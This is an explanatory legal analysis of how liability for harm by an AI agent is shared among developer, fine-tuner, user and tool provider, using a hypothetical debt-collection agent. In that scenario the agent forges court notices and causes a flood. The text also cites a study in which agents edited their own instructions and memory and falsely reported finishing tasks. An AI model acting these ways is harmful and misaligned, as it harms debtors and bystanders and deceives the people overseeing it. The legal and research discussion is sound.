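A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Suppose that testing the agent for dangerous shutdowns costs the fine-tuner $10,000, and that without the test each customer's agent has a 5 per cent chance of causing a $20,000 flood. The expected loss is $1,000 per customer, so the test is not worth its price for one customer. With fifty customers, the expected loss is $50,000, and skipping the test is careless.

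Judges rarely have such figures, and English judges weigh the same considerations without the formula. But the formula does explain why a supplier with many customers may have to test more than any one customer does. The user looks careless too, because having an employee approve each shutdown would cost almost nothing. The tool provider's liability depends largely on whether it knew its connector controlled people's heating.

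### When someone else acts in between

All four parties may have been necessary causes of the flood. Each will argue that somebody else's later act was the real cause. American lawyers call an act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability a *superseding cause*, and English lawyers say it *breaks the chain of causation*.

Many intervening acts do not relieve the earlier party of liability. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to find a disc jockey driving around the area. Two teenagers chased his car at up to 80 miles an hour, and one of them forced another motorist off the road, killing him. The Supreme Court of California upheld a verdict against the station. The teenagers chose to drive recklessly, but the contest gave them a reason to, and the station should have foreseen that they would.

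A third party's crime does not always break the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief took some jewellery. The Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because the reason for locking the door was to keep thieves out. American courts apply much the same principle. If the defendant was careless because of the risk that someone would act in a certain way, that person's act does not excuse the defendant.

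The fine-tuner therefore cannot escape liability for the flood by pointing to the user's hasty deadline. Its customers are firms that want their money quickly, and it should have expected some of them to supervise the agent badly. It has a stronger argument if the user deliberately orders the agent to freeze people out of their homes, and the developer of a general-purpose model would have a stronger one still. But a court might hold the fine-tuner liable even then, because a company that sells relentless debt collection should expect some of its customers to be unscrupulous.

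The agent's own choice of means is a weak excuse for a defendant, because the agent is not a person whose free decision could relieve others of liability. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

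AB 316 bars the defense that the agent acted on its own, but a victim must still prove duty, breach and causation, and a defendant can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. That argument is harder to win than the barred one because the defendant has to address what it knew or should have known. The tool provider may fall outside the statute if it only supplies an ordinary messaging service.

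### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Most legal scholars who have written about AI liability prefer alternatives to negligence. Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defends negligence for *foundation models*, general-purpose models that developers train on very large amounts of data and others then adapt.

Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to hack into a cryptocurrency wallet and steal the contents. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay, even though it had only built a model that teaches well. Ramakrishnan thinks such a rule would discourage developers from releasing models with useful abilities, because they would pay for every misuse but receive only part of the benefit. Under negligence, a court can weigh the benefits when it decides whether the release was reasonable.

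Negligence also covers more situations than the alternatives. Product liability generally requires someone to have sold or distributed a product, so it may not apply when a company uses a model internally and the model escapes, as one did before the attack on Hugging Face, or when someone steals the model. Another alternative, *vicarious liability*, would make a developer liable for its model's wrongs much as an employer is liable for an employee's. But a court would then need a standard for the model's conduct. If the court compared the model with human professionals, and most of them already relied on the same model, the model could never fall below the standard.

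Ramakrishnan concedes that negligence has a serious gap and illustrates it with an example close to the debt case. A user tells an agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent defrauds a stranger. The developer was careless, but under the rule in *Ultramares* it owed the stranger no duty. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to an owner whose parrot escapes and utters convincing stock tips. Anyone who loses money trading on those tips has no claim against the owner, and current law treats the fraudulent agent no differently from the parrot.

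To close the gap, Ramakrishnan would have American courts recognise a new duty for developers to take care not to release agents that do things which would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. This would cover fraud without making developers liable for every financial loss their models cause. One precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. The bank allegedly knew or should have known that he was likely to commit fraud. A developer is even more closely connected to its agent than the bank was to its employee, because it created the agent's tendencies as well as putting it to work.

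That reasoning fits the fine-tuner in the debt case at least as well as the developer, since the fine-tuner trained the agent not to give up. Ramakrishnan also argues that leading developers should not be able to deny responsibility for dangerous behaviour now, because they have promised governments that they will guard against it. This argument fits the fine-tuner less well, since a small debt-collection company has probably made no such promise. For suppliers other than developers, Ramakrishnan suggests that courts might require gross negligence or recklessness, so the fine-tuner's liability would depend heavily on whether a court treated it as a developer.

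### A malfunction doctrine and its difficulties

Even when a company owes a duty of care, a victim has to prove that it was careless, and the AI industry has most of the evidence and expertise. Ramakrishnan proposes a *malfunction doctrine*, under which a victim could take her case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model behaved in a clearly flawed way. The jury could find for her but would not have to. In a stronger version, the company would have to prove that it had been careful.

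American courts already do something similar under *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a jury may infer that someone in the warehouse was careless. Ramakrishnan suggests that a model has malfunctioned if it did something that would be seriously unlawful for a human to do, or if it violated a clear expectation of safety. The forged notices meet the first test. The boiler shutdown probably meets the second, even if a human who did it by mistake would have committed no crime.

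Inferring carelessness from a malfunction is reasonable only if most malfunctions come from careless parties. Suppose one fine-tuner in ten is careless, and careless fine-tuners' agents forge documents in 5 jobs in 1,000, while careful ones' agents do so in 1 job in 1,000. If the fine-tuners share 10,000 jobs equally, the careless ones cause 5 incidents and the careful ones cause 9, so a jury that inferred carelessness from a forgery alone would usually be wrong. If careless fine-tuners' agents instead forged documents in 20 jobs in 1,000, they would cause 20 of the 29 incidents, and the inference would be reasonable. Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for agents, so the weaker version of the doctrine, which allows the jury to reject the inference, is easier to justify.

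A second difficulty is that a malfunction in an AI chain may show that someone was careless without showing who. Courts traditionally limited *res ipsa loquitur* to things under the defendant's exclusive control, but Ramakrishnan thinks that control is not much help in identifying a careless developer. The Supreme Court of California relaxed the requirement in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). A patient had woken from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and the court let him proceed against the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him, leaving them to explain what had happened. But they had all been looking after the same unconscious man, whereas a developer that has never heard of the user may have no explanation to give.

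The malfunction doctrine does give companies a reason to test their models. Ramakrishnan worries that liability discourages such testing, because a bad result can become evidence against the company. A fine-tuner that never tests has no such results, but under the malfunction doctrine the victim could reach a jury without them, and the fine-tuner's best defense would be a record of careful testing.

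This would reduce the problem but not remove it. The threat of damages also can do little to deter a company from risks so large that paying for the harm would bankrupt it. Ramakrishnan, who argued in 2024 that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, now thinks governments urgently need powers to make developers investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt.

### When the maker of a part is liable

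Product liability law already covers goods made by several companies. In the United States, a component supplier is liable if the component itself is defective and the defect causes the harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. Otherwise, the supplier of a sound component is not liable for harm caused by what the buyer builds with it.

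A supplier that works closely with the buyer does not always take a substantial part in integrating its component into the finished product. In 2006, a federal court in Florida held that designing seats together with the carmaker did not by itself mean that a company had taken a substantial part in integrating them into Saturn cars.

In the debt case, the developer's base model is a component of the fine-tuner's agent. If experts find that the base model forges documents in 5 out of 100 test runs before fine-tuning, the victims can argue that it was defective when the developer supplied it. If it forges nothing until the fine-tuner trains it, the victims would have to show that the developer helped integrate it into the agent, perhaps by choosing training examples of persistent debt collection. The tool provider's connector worked as intended, so it was probably not defective. The user deployed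 the agent but did not sell it, so the user would normally face a claim for negligence rather than product liability.

*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) recommends this body of law as a guide to the three stages of an AI system: programming, fine-tuning and implementation. Its factors include the parties' relative expertise, the stage at which precautions would be most efficient, whether a supplier should have foreseen the particular use, and how much the supplier contributed to the outcome. These factors can conflict, because the developer has more expertise but the fine-tuner knows more about the use. The fine-tuner seems the better party to hold liable, since it could have tested for forged threats before selling the agent.

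### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The leading attempt to apply these rules to an AI supplier was a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. He began using the Character.AI app in April 2023, became deeply attached to chatbots that played fictional characters, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google.

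Google had not released the app, so Garcia needed a theory that connected Google to the harm. Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on a language model called LaMDA. According to her complaint, Google refused to release LaMDA to the public in 2021 because of its safety and fairness policies, and the two left to start their own company. She alleged that they had first built the model behind Character.AI at Google, and that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to it. In May 2023, Google also agreed to supply cloud computing. In August 2024, it licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders.

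In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let the other claims proceed. She held that the chatbot app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from its design, such as the lack of age checks, rather than from ideas the chatbots expressed. She also held that the defendants owed a duty of care, because Florida law imposes one on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and is in a position to control it. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbots' output as speech that the US Constitution protects.

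Conway allowed two theories against Google. The first was that Google had supplied a component, because Garcia alleged that it had contributed its own technology directly. It would not have been enough for Character Technologies to use technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. The second was that Google might have taken a substantial part in the integration, because the complaint said that the app "wouldn't be a product" without Google's chips.

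This last point is doubtful. A company does not decide how a chatbot talks to a teenager just by renting out computing power, and according to the complaint itself, the app had been on the web for months before the cloud partnership. The allegation about the underlying model was much stronger. Google denied it, and The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (2025) quotes a spokesperson saying that Google "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it.

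The second theory was aiding and abetting. Conway required actual knowledge of the wrong and found it plausible that Google had this knowledge, because its employees had researched the dangers of LaMDA. She used the six factors from *Halberstam* to assess Google's assistance, and distinguished *Taamneh* because Google had adapted its services to this customer, whereas anyone could open a Twitter account. But knowing that LaMDA was risky falls short of knowing that another company was selling a defective product. Two weeks after the ruling, the US Supreme Court decided *Smith & Wesson*, which would have given Google another argument, though Florida's courts need not follow it.

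No court decided whether the allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reports that the agreement also covered the founders and that the defendants settled four other cases. The ruling remains a trial judge's opinion, which other courts may find persuasive but do not have to follow.

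Character.AI was bankrupt by October 2026, as Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, so a victim who could sue only that company might win but collect very little.

### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) expressly defines software as a product, a question that American courts have left open. Member states must apply it to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, while the previous directive, from 1985, continues to govern older ones. The new Directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who gives away a fine-tuned model is not liable under it.

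The manufacturer of a defective product is liable whether or not it was careless. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective and the manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration. Components include digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. A tool provider's connector could qualify, though the provider would be liable only if the connector itself was defective.

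A company that substantially modifies someone else's product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, also counts as a manufacturer. Unless product safety rules set another threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk. Training a general-purpose model to pursue debtors could well meet both conditions. DataGuidance notes that a software update or an AI system's continued learning can also be a substantial modification.

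The fine-tuner would probably be liable in any case, because it sells the agent under its own name. The definition matters more to the developer, which can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it released the model. It loses that defence if the defect comes from a substantial modification within its control, including one it authorised. A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service is therefore more exposed than one whose model someone altered without permission.

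The Directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court must presume that a product is defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has required;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage; or
- the damage resulted from an obvious malfunction in ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

Once the claimant establishes a defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of such a defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant can have the court presume a defect or a causal link by showing that it is likely. The defendant may rebut each presumption. The rule on malfunctions goes further than the weaker version of Ramakrishnan's proposal, because the court must draw the inference unless the defendant disproves it.

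Intervening acts matter less in product liability than in negligence. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim, so the fine-tuner could not blame the user to reduce what it owed the man with the flooded home. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and they settle their shares among themselves under national law.

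England is outside the new regime. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 follows the 1985 directive, and lawyers still disagree about whether software by itself is a product under the Act.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act mainly regulates companies before harm occurs, but a breach of its safety rules can help a victim prove a defect. Many of its duties fall on the *provider*, roughly the company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market. Some duties concern *high-risk* systems, those whose use the Act treats as especially dangerous to health, safety or rights. Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate and hand over necessary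 information, unless it had clearly said that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest, and they would probably not apply to the debt case anyway. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but not collecting their debts.

A separate threshold applies to general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a fine-tuner becomes the provider of a modified model if its training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the developer used 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, the fine-tuner would have to use more than 10²⁵ to become a provider. Fine-tuning a model to collect debts might take 10²⁰, a hundred-thousandth of that amount. The threshold is easy to apply, but it doesn't measure risk. Experiments have found that quite modest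 fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, so a fine-tuner far below the threshold can still count as a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive.

The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue for negligence and similar wrongs. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on each country's law. For example, French law generally compensates financial loss caused by someone's fault, while German negligence law usually does not.

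### The notices and the flood

The debt case shows that liability depends heavily on the kind of loss. The table applies only if a victim can prove carelessness in the United States or a defect under the Directive.

| Loss | Negligence in most American states | The EU Directive |
|---|---|---|
| $200 that a debtor paid because of a forged notice | Usually no, because it is pure economic loss | No |
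| An anxiety disorder that a doctor diagnoses after a debtor receives a forged notice | Only in limited circumstances | Yes, if it is medically recognised |
| $20,000 of flood damage to a private home | Yes | Yes |
| Flood damage to equipment used only for work | Yes | No |
| Clients that the law firm loses because of the forgeries | Usually no | No, and only natural persons can claim |

The Directive covers death, personal injury, damage to most private property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It also covers financial losses that result from these harms. The man with the flooded home could claim for a hotel as well as the repairs. A debtor with an anxiety disorder could claim for therapy and lost wages, but not for the $200, because the disorder did not cause the payment.

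The 300 people who paid may not need either set of rules. The user received money it was never owed, and courts in the United States and England ordinarily order the return of money paid by mistake, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. If the user has become insolvent, this claim would be worth little, and the victims would have to seek compensation from the suppliers. In most American states, they would then need a judge willing to adopt something like Ramakrishnan's new duty.

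## Dividing a loss among several contributors

Suppose a judge lets the victims in the debt case sue for negligence, and a jury finds all four parties careless, including a tool provider that ignored complaints. The jury puts 50 per cent of the fault on the fine-tuner, 30 on the user, 15 on the developer and 5 on the tool provider. If all four can pay, the victims recover their $60,000 however the law divides the loss. But if the fine-tuner is insolvent, someone else has to bear its $30,000 share.

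### Who bears the missing share

Under several liability, the victims bear any share that an insolvent party can't pay. The three solvent parties pay only their own percentages, so a debtor who lost $200 gets $100 back.

Under joint and several liability, the solvent parties bear any insolvent party's share. The victims can collect the full $60,000 from whichever party is easiest to sue. If they choose the developer, it pays and then brings a *contribution claim* against the user and the tool provider.

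The solvent parties still have to divide the fine-tuner's share among themselves. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a California case, *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, in which two solvent defendants were 10 and 40 per cent at fault and the other wrongdoer could not pay. The court divided the shortfall in proportion to fault rather than equally, so the defendants' shares became 20 and 80 per cent. This method is now much more common in the United States than an equal split. The table applies it to the debt case.

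| Rule | Victims recover | User pays | Developer pays | Tool provider pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $30,000 | $18,000 | $9,000 | $3,000 |
| Joint and several liability, after contribution | $60,000 | $36,000 | $18,000 | $6,000 |
| Joint and several liability only for a defendant at least 51 per cent at fault | $30,000 | $18,000 | $9,000 | $3,000 |

The last row is a compromise that some American states have adopted, with varying thresholds. Pennsylvania's threshold is 60 per cent. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a jury there put 19 per cent of the fault on an employee and 45 per cent on the employer. The court added the two figures because an employer is legally responsible for its employee's wrongs, and the total of 64 per cent made the employer liable for the whole loss. In California, defendants are jointly and severally liable for financial losses but only severally liable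 for pain and suffering. English law generally makes wrongdoers who cause the same damage jointly and severally liable, and a judge then sets contributions at what is just and equitable, given each party's responsibility.

Joint and several liability can be hard on a minor contributor. If the user became insolvent too, the tool provider would bear $15,000, five times its original share. But otherwise the shortfall would fall on the victims, who did nothing careless.

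That argument is weaker if a victim was careless too. Under *comparative fault*, a debtor who ignored an obvious warning sign and was 10 per cent to blame would recover $180 of the $200. A few American states keep the older rule of *contributory negligence*, under which that debtor would recover nothing. Many others bar a claim only when the victim's share of the fault reaches 50 or 51 per cent.

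Intent can also change how a loss is divided. Some states that have restricted joint and several liability keep it for people who acted intentionally, and a model statute that a number of states have adopted bars those people from seeking contribution from the other parties. A user who read the log and let the agent continue could therefore owe everything debtors paid on the later notices, with no claim against the other three.

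### Jurors who blame the software

A jury usually sets the percentages, and jurors may want to give some of the fault to the AI. Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 American participants two accident scenarios each and asked them to divide the fault among the victim, the company that deployed an AI system, the system's user and the system. Of the participants who passed the attention checks, 36 per cent gave the system some of the fault in at least one scenario. The researchers then explained that software cannot bear legal fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

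In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the system, at least part of its share moved to the victim or the user rather than to the deployer. Much of this was arithmetic, since removing the system's 15 points and scaling the rest up to 100 raises every other share. But in 26 answers, the victim or user gained more than scaling would explain. Some of those changes may have been reasonable, because the researchers had designed two of the four scenarios so that the deployer did not contribute to the harm.

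Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. This would help a victim when blame shifts from a rich deployer to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts to the victim, because courts first subtract the victim's own share from the damages.

### Indemnities

Companies in an AI supply chain often agree in advance who will pay, for instance through an *indemnity*, a promise to cover someone else's liability. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers from copyright claims over material that its AI software generated. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) suggest in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* that such a promise can attract customers and commit Microsoft to investing more in avoiding infringement.

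An indemnity does not bind the victims. If the fine-tuner had promised to indemnify the user, the user would still owe the victims, and the promise would be worth little now that the fine-tuner is insolvent. A developer with enough bargaining power can also require its customers to indemnify it, which leaves it with less reason to prevent losses.

A Colorado law signed in May 2026 restricts such agreements for claims of discrimination in decisions that automated systems materially influence, such as those about jobs, housing and loans. Developers and deployers cannot shift responsibility for these claims by contract, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as introduced, still let them insure against that liability. Courts divide fault according to each party's relative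 responsibility, and Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* notes that the law creates no joint and several liability beyond what already exists. An earlier bill in the Colorado General Assembly would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable.

### Calculating a share

A jury's "15 per cent" is a judgement, and another jury might have said 25. Two formal measures offer a calculation instead.

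The first is the *degree of responsibility*, which Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define as:

*degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)*

Here *k* is the fewest other changes needed before the party's act becomes decisive. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each winning vote is already decisive, so *k* is 0 and each winning voter scores 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch before one vote decided the result, so *k* is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. A party whose act was not a cause scores 0.

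This measure can handle cases where the "but for" test fails, such as the man who paid after ten false notices when eight would have been enough. Removing two notices makes each of the remaining eight decisive, so each sender scores 1/3. In the debt case, all four parties were necessary, so each scores 1. The scores add up to 4, so they cannot be used as shares of the $60,000.

The *Shapley value*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, always adds up to the whole. Imagine the parties joining one at a time, in every possible order. Each party's share is the average of what it adds at the moment it joins:

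*share of party i = average over all orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)]*

*S* is the group that joined before party *i*, and *v* is the harm a group would cause by itself. Four parties can join in 24 orders. If the harm requires all four, none occurs until the last one joins, and each party is last in 6 of the orders. Each is therefore responsible for 1/4 of the loss, or $15,000.

The agent might instead have used two connectors from different companies, either of which would have been enough. One connector would then have to drop out before the other became decisive, so each scores 1/2 on the first measure, while the developer, fine-tuner and user still score 1. The Shapley value now averages over the 120 orders in which the five parties could join. A connector completes the chain only if the developer, fine-tuner and user have joined and the other connector has not, which happens in 6 orders.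 Each connector therefore gets 0.05, or $3,000. The other three parties divide the remaining 0.90 equally, so each gets 0.30, or $18,000.

The Shapley value also depends on how a court counts the parties. If two companies had each done a necessary half of the fine-tuning, there would be five necessary parties, each with 1/5 of the loss. The share for fine-tuning would rise from 1/4 to 2/5, although the work was the same.

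Neither measure accounts for fault. Suppose again that the agent forges notices in 60 of 100 test runs with the debt-collection training and in 5 without it, and that it cannot act if the model, the connector or the user's task is missing. If harm is measured by those rates, the fine-tuner adds 55 when it joins last and nothing otherwise, so its average across all joining orders is 13.75. Each of the others averages about 15.4. Of the $60,000, the fine-tuner would pay $13,750 and each of the others about $15,417, even though the fine-tuner's training made forgery twelve times as likely.

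Intent doesn't change the scores either. They would be the same if the user had ordered the forgeries, as long as all four parties were still necessary. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and alternative actions, and they acknowledge that moral judgements seem to require both.

### Adding blame and intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, try to supply what is missing. Their degree of blameworthiness measures how much an alternative action would have reduced the chance of harm, with a discount for what the alternative would have cost:

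*blameworthiness = (p − p′) × (N − extra cost) / N*

The probability of harm is *p* after the action taken and *p′* after the alternative. *N* is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and a larger *N* makes cost less of an excuse. The calculation uses the alternative that gives the highest score. Suppose the fine-tuner could have spent $10,000 on changes that cut the chance of forgery from 0.60 to 0.05, and that *N* is $100,000. The fine-tuner's blameworthiness is (0.60 − 0.05) × (1 − 10,000/100,000), or about 0.5.

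The formula can use either the probabilities the person believed or those the person should have believed. A doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings may honestly think it is safe, but the formula can use what he would have learned by reading them. A court has to decide which probabilities to use, a choice much like the one between recklessness and negligence.

Under their definition, roughly, a person intends an outcome if they would not have done the same thing had it made no difference to that outcome. Louis bombs a restaurant table to kill his cousin Rufus, who is having lunch with Sibella. He would not have planted the bomb if it could not affect Rufus, but he would have planted it even if Sibella were certain to be unharmed. He therefore intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella. By the same test, the user in the debt case intended to get paid but did not intend the forgeries.

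This definition is narrower than some legal ones. If Louis knew that the bomb was virtually certain to kill Sibella, American and English courts could treat him as intending her death. The result can also depend on how someone describes the events. If a user knowingly relies on forged notices, the debtors' distress counts as intended in a model that treats deceiving and distressing them as one event, but may not in a model that separates the two.

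### Blame for failing to coordinate

Individual blameworthiness gives strange results when many people contribute to a harm. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if at least 10 fishermen overfish. Each expects the others to overfish and so thinks his own restraint would change nothing. They all overfish and the fish die out, yet each fisherman's blameworthiness is close to zero.

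Friedenberg and Halpern first calculate how far a group's members could have reduced the chance of harm by coordinating, and discount that by how difficult coordinating would have been. A group of fishermen is barely to blame if they had no common language, but very much to blame if they could easily have agreed on fines. They then use the Shapley value to divide the group's blame among its members. It is the only method that distributes all the blame, ignores the members' names, and gives a member at least as much blame in one case as in another if he adds at least as much to every group's blame.

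In one example, a committee fails to pass a bill. One member believes that changing her vote would have cost her 2,000 units, and another believes it would have cost her 500. The group's blameworthiness is about 0.39 under either member's beliefs, but the first member's share is 0.073 and the second's is 0.120.

In the debt case, this method makes the parties' lack of contact part of the reason for blaming them. Suppose the developer knew that its model fabricates documents under pressure, and a warning would have let the fine-tuner fix the problem. Neither could have prevented the forgeries alone, and the other two parties could not have helped. If coordination would have cut the chance of forgery by 0.50 and the discount for cost is 10 per cent, the group's blameworthiness is 0.45. The developer and the fine-tuner each get half of that, 0.225, and the user and the tool provider get none.

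This is a better guide to fault than dividing the loss into quarters, but a court would rarely have the probabilities it needs. Some philosophers also doubt that group blame is always divisible. Friedenberg and Halpern cite one who compares it to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients, not from fixed amounts of each. They do not think joint and several liability makes every defendant fully blameworthy. In their view, the law has other aims when it decides whom the victim can collect from, and blame matters more when the defendants later seek contributions from each other.

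### How the split affects care

How a loss is divided also affects how careful the parties are beforehand. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a standard economic principle to AI chains: liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply, and if several parties can reduce it, any of them that faces no liability will invest too little in doing so.

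A party that expects to pay only part of a loss may also spend too little on preventing it. Suppose a $20,000 test by the fine-tuner would prevent an otherwise certain loss of $60,000. A fine-tuner that expects to bear the whole loss will buy the test, but one that expects to pay a quarter of it saves $5,000 by skipping the test. Negligence law reduces this problem when the other three parties have been careful, because the fine-tuner is then the only one liable and faces the full $60,000. If they have been careless too, the fine-tuner can again expect to share the loss and has less reason to buy the test.

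Economists disagree about whether it matters which company is liable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing firms. The provider may invest too little in safety because it does not receive the full benefit. Making it liable for accidents does not change its investment, because it passes the cost on in its fees. A minimum safety standard raises investment, but a strict one may drive the provider out of the market.

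De Chiara and colleagues find that it matters whether the user or the developer of an AI is liable. In their model, making the user liable gives the user the right incentive to check the AI's output, but leaves the developer no reason to make the AI more accurate. User liability is better only if it leads the user to check and the checking is important enough. Once the AI is accurate enough without checking, the developer should be liable. But better technology can make things worse for a time if users stop checking while it is still worthwhile.

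The two models differ in what customers can see. In Tsoy's model, firms negotiate fees after the provider has chosen its level of safety, so the provider can charge more for greater safety. In the model by De Chiara and colleagues, the user cannot observe the developer's investment and so cannot reward it. The second assumption seems closer to the debt case, since the user is unlikely to know how thoroughly the fine-tuner tested its agent.

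More liability does not always produce more care. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models a doctor who may be liable for relying on a tool that works less well for disadvantaged patients. As this liability rises, the doctor can go from overusing the tool to underusing it, and then to overusing it again, depending on how strongly the liability affects the firm's design of the tool.

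These models suggest that the user and the fine-tuner should share the risk in the debt case, since the user could have checked the notices and the fine-tuner could have tested the training, but they do not give percentages. The fine-tuner has less reason to be careful if it could not pay the damages anyway. Hay and Spier, whose 2005 work De Chiara and colleagues discuss, found that it may be desirable to make a manufacturer pay whatever damages its product's users cannot. If a similar rule made the developer cover the fine-tuner's shortfall, the developer would have a reason to require its fine-tuners to carry insurance.

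## What the records show about cause and purpose

A victim who sues a company in an AI chain has to prove what that company did, and often what its staff knew. AI agents leave far more records than human wrongdoers usually do, but those records are divided among several companies. Most of them also describe what the agent did, while the legal question is what people and companies intended or knew.

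### What an AI chain records

| Record | Who usually has it | What it could show in the debt case |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, the instructions people give the agent | The user and whoever runs the model | Whether anyone asked for court notices |
| Tool calls, the agent's requests to other software | The tool provider and whoever runs the agent | Which notices went out, when and to whom |
| Reasoning text, which a model writes while working towards an answer or action | Whoever runs the model, though developers often give customers only a summary | How the agent got from unpaid invoices to forgery |
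| Training data | The developer for the base model, the fine-tuner for the extra training | Whether the examples included bluffs or threats |
| Test results | Whoever ran the tests | Whether fake legal threats appeared before release |
| Access records | Each company, for its own staff and customers | Whether the user opened the log on the first evening |

Of the items in the table, access records may matter most when a claim depends on knowledge. A log full of forged notices cannot establish the user's state of mind if nobody at the firm opened it.

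Victims in the United States can demand these records in discovery, and under the EU's Product Liability Directive a company that withholds them risks a presumption that its product was defective. A company that has lost them may be better off, because a judge in a US federal court can tell jurors to presume that missing electronic records were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. A fine-tuner that deletes its logs every thirty days to save money does not have that intent, unless it keeps deleting them because it expects a lawsuit.

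Records can also be wrong. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise, and this presumption helped the Post Office convict hundreds of sub-postmasters on evidence from its faulty Horizon accounting software. An AI agent may also be able to write to its own records. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, memory files and control of their own virtual computers, and let twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to make them misbehave. The agents could edit their own instructions and memory, and several reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed they had not. In the debt case, the tool provider's copy of the messages is therefore better evidence than the agent's report of what it sent.

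### Finding the step that went wrong

A complete log can run to millions of words, so researchers have tried using language models to search it. The best-known test, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), uses 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together, for example one planning and another browsing the web. People read each log and labelled the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step where a correct action would have made the run succeed. This is a version of the "but for" test that selects the earliest cause when there are several.

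The researchers tried having a model read the whole log at once, go through it one step at a time, or repeatedly decide which half contained the mistake. The best results were 53.5 per cent for naming the agent and 14.2 per cent for naming the decisive step. The second figure is too low for the method to be credible as expert testimony.

Naming the agent is easier than naming the step because one agent may act many times in a run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a model can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent.

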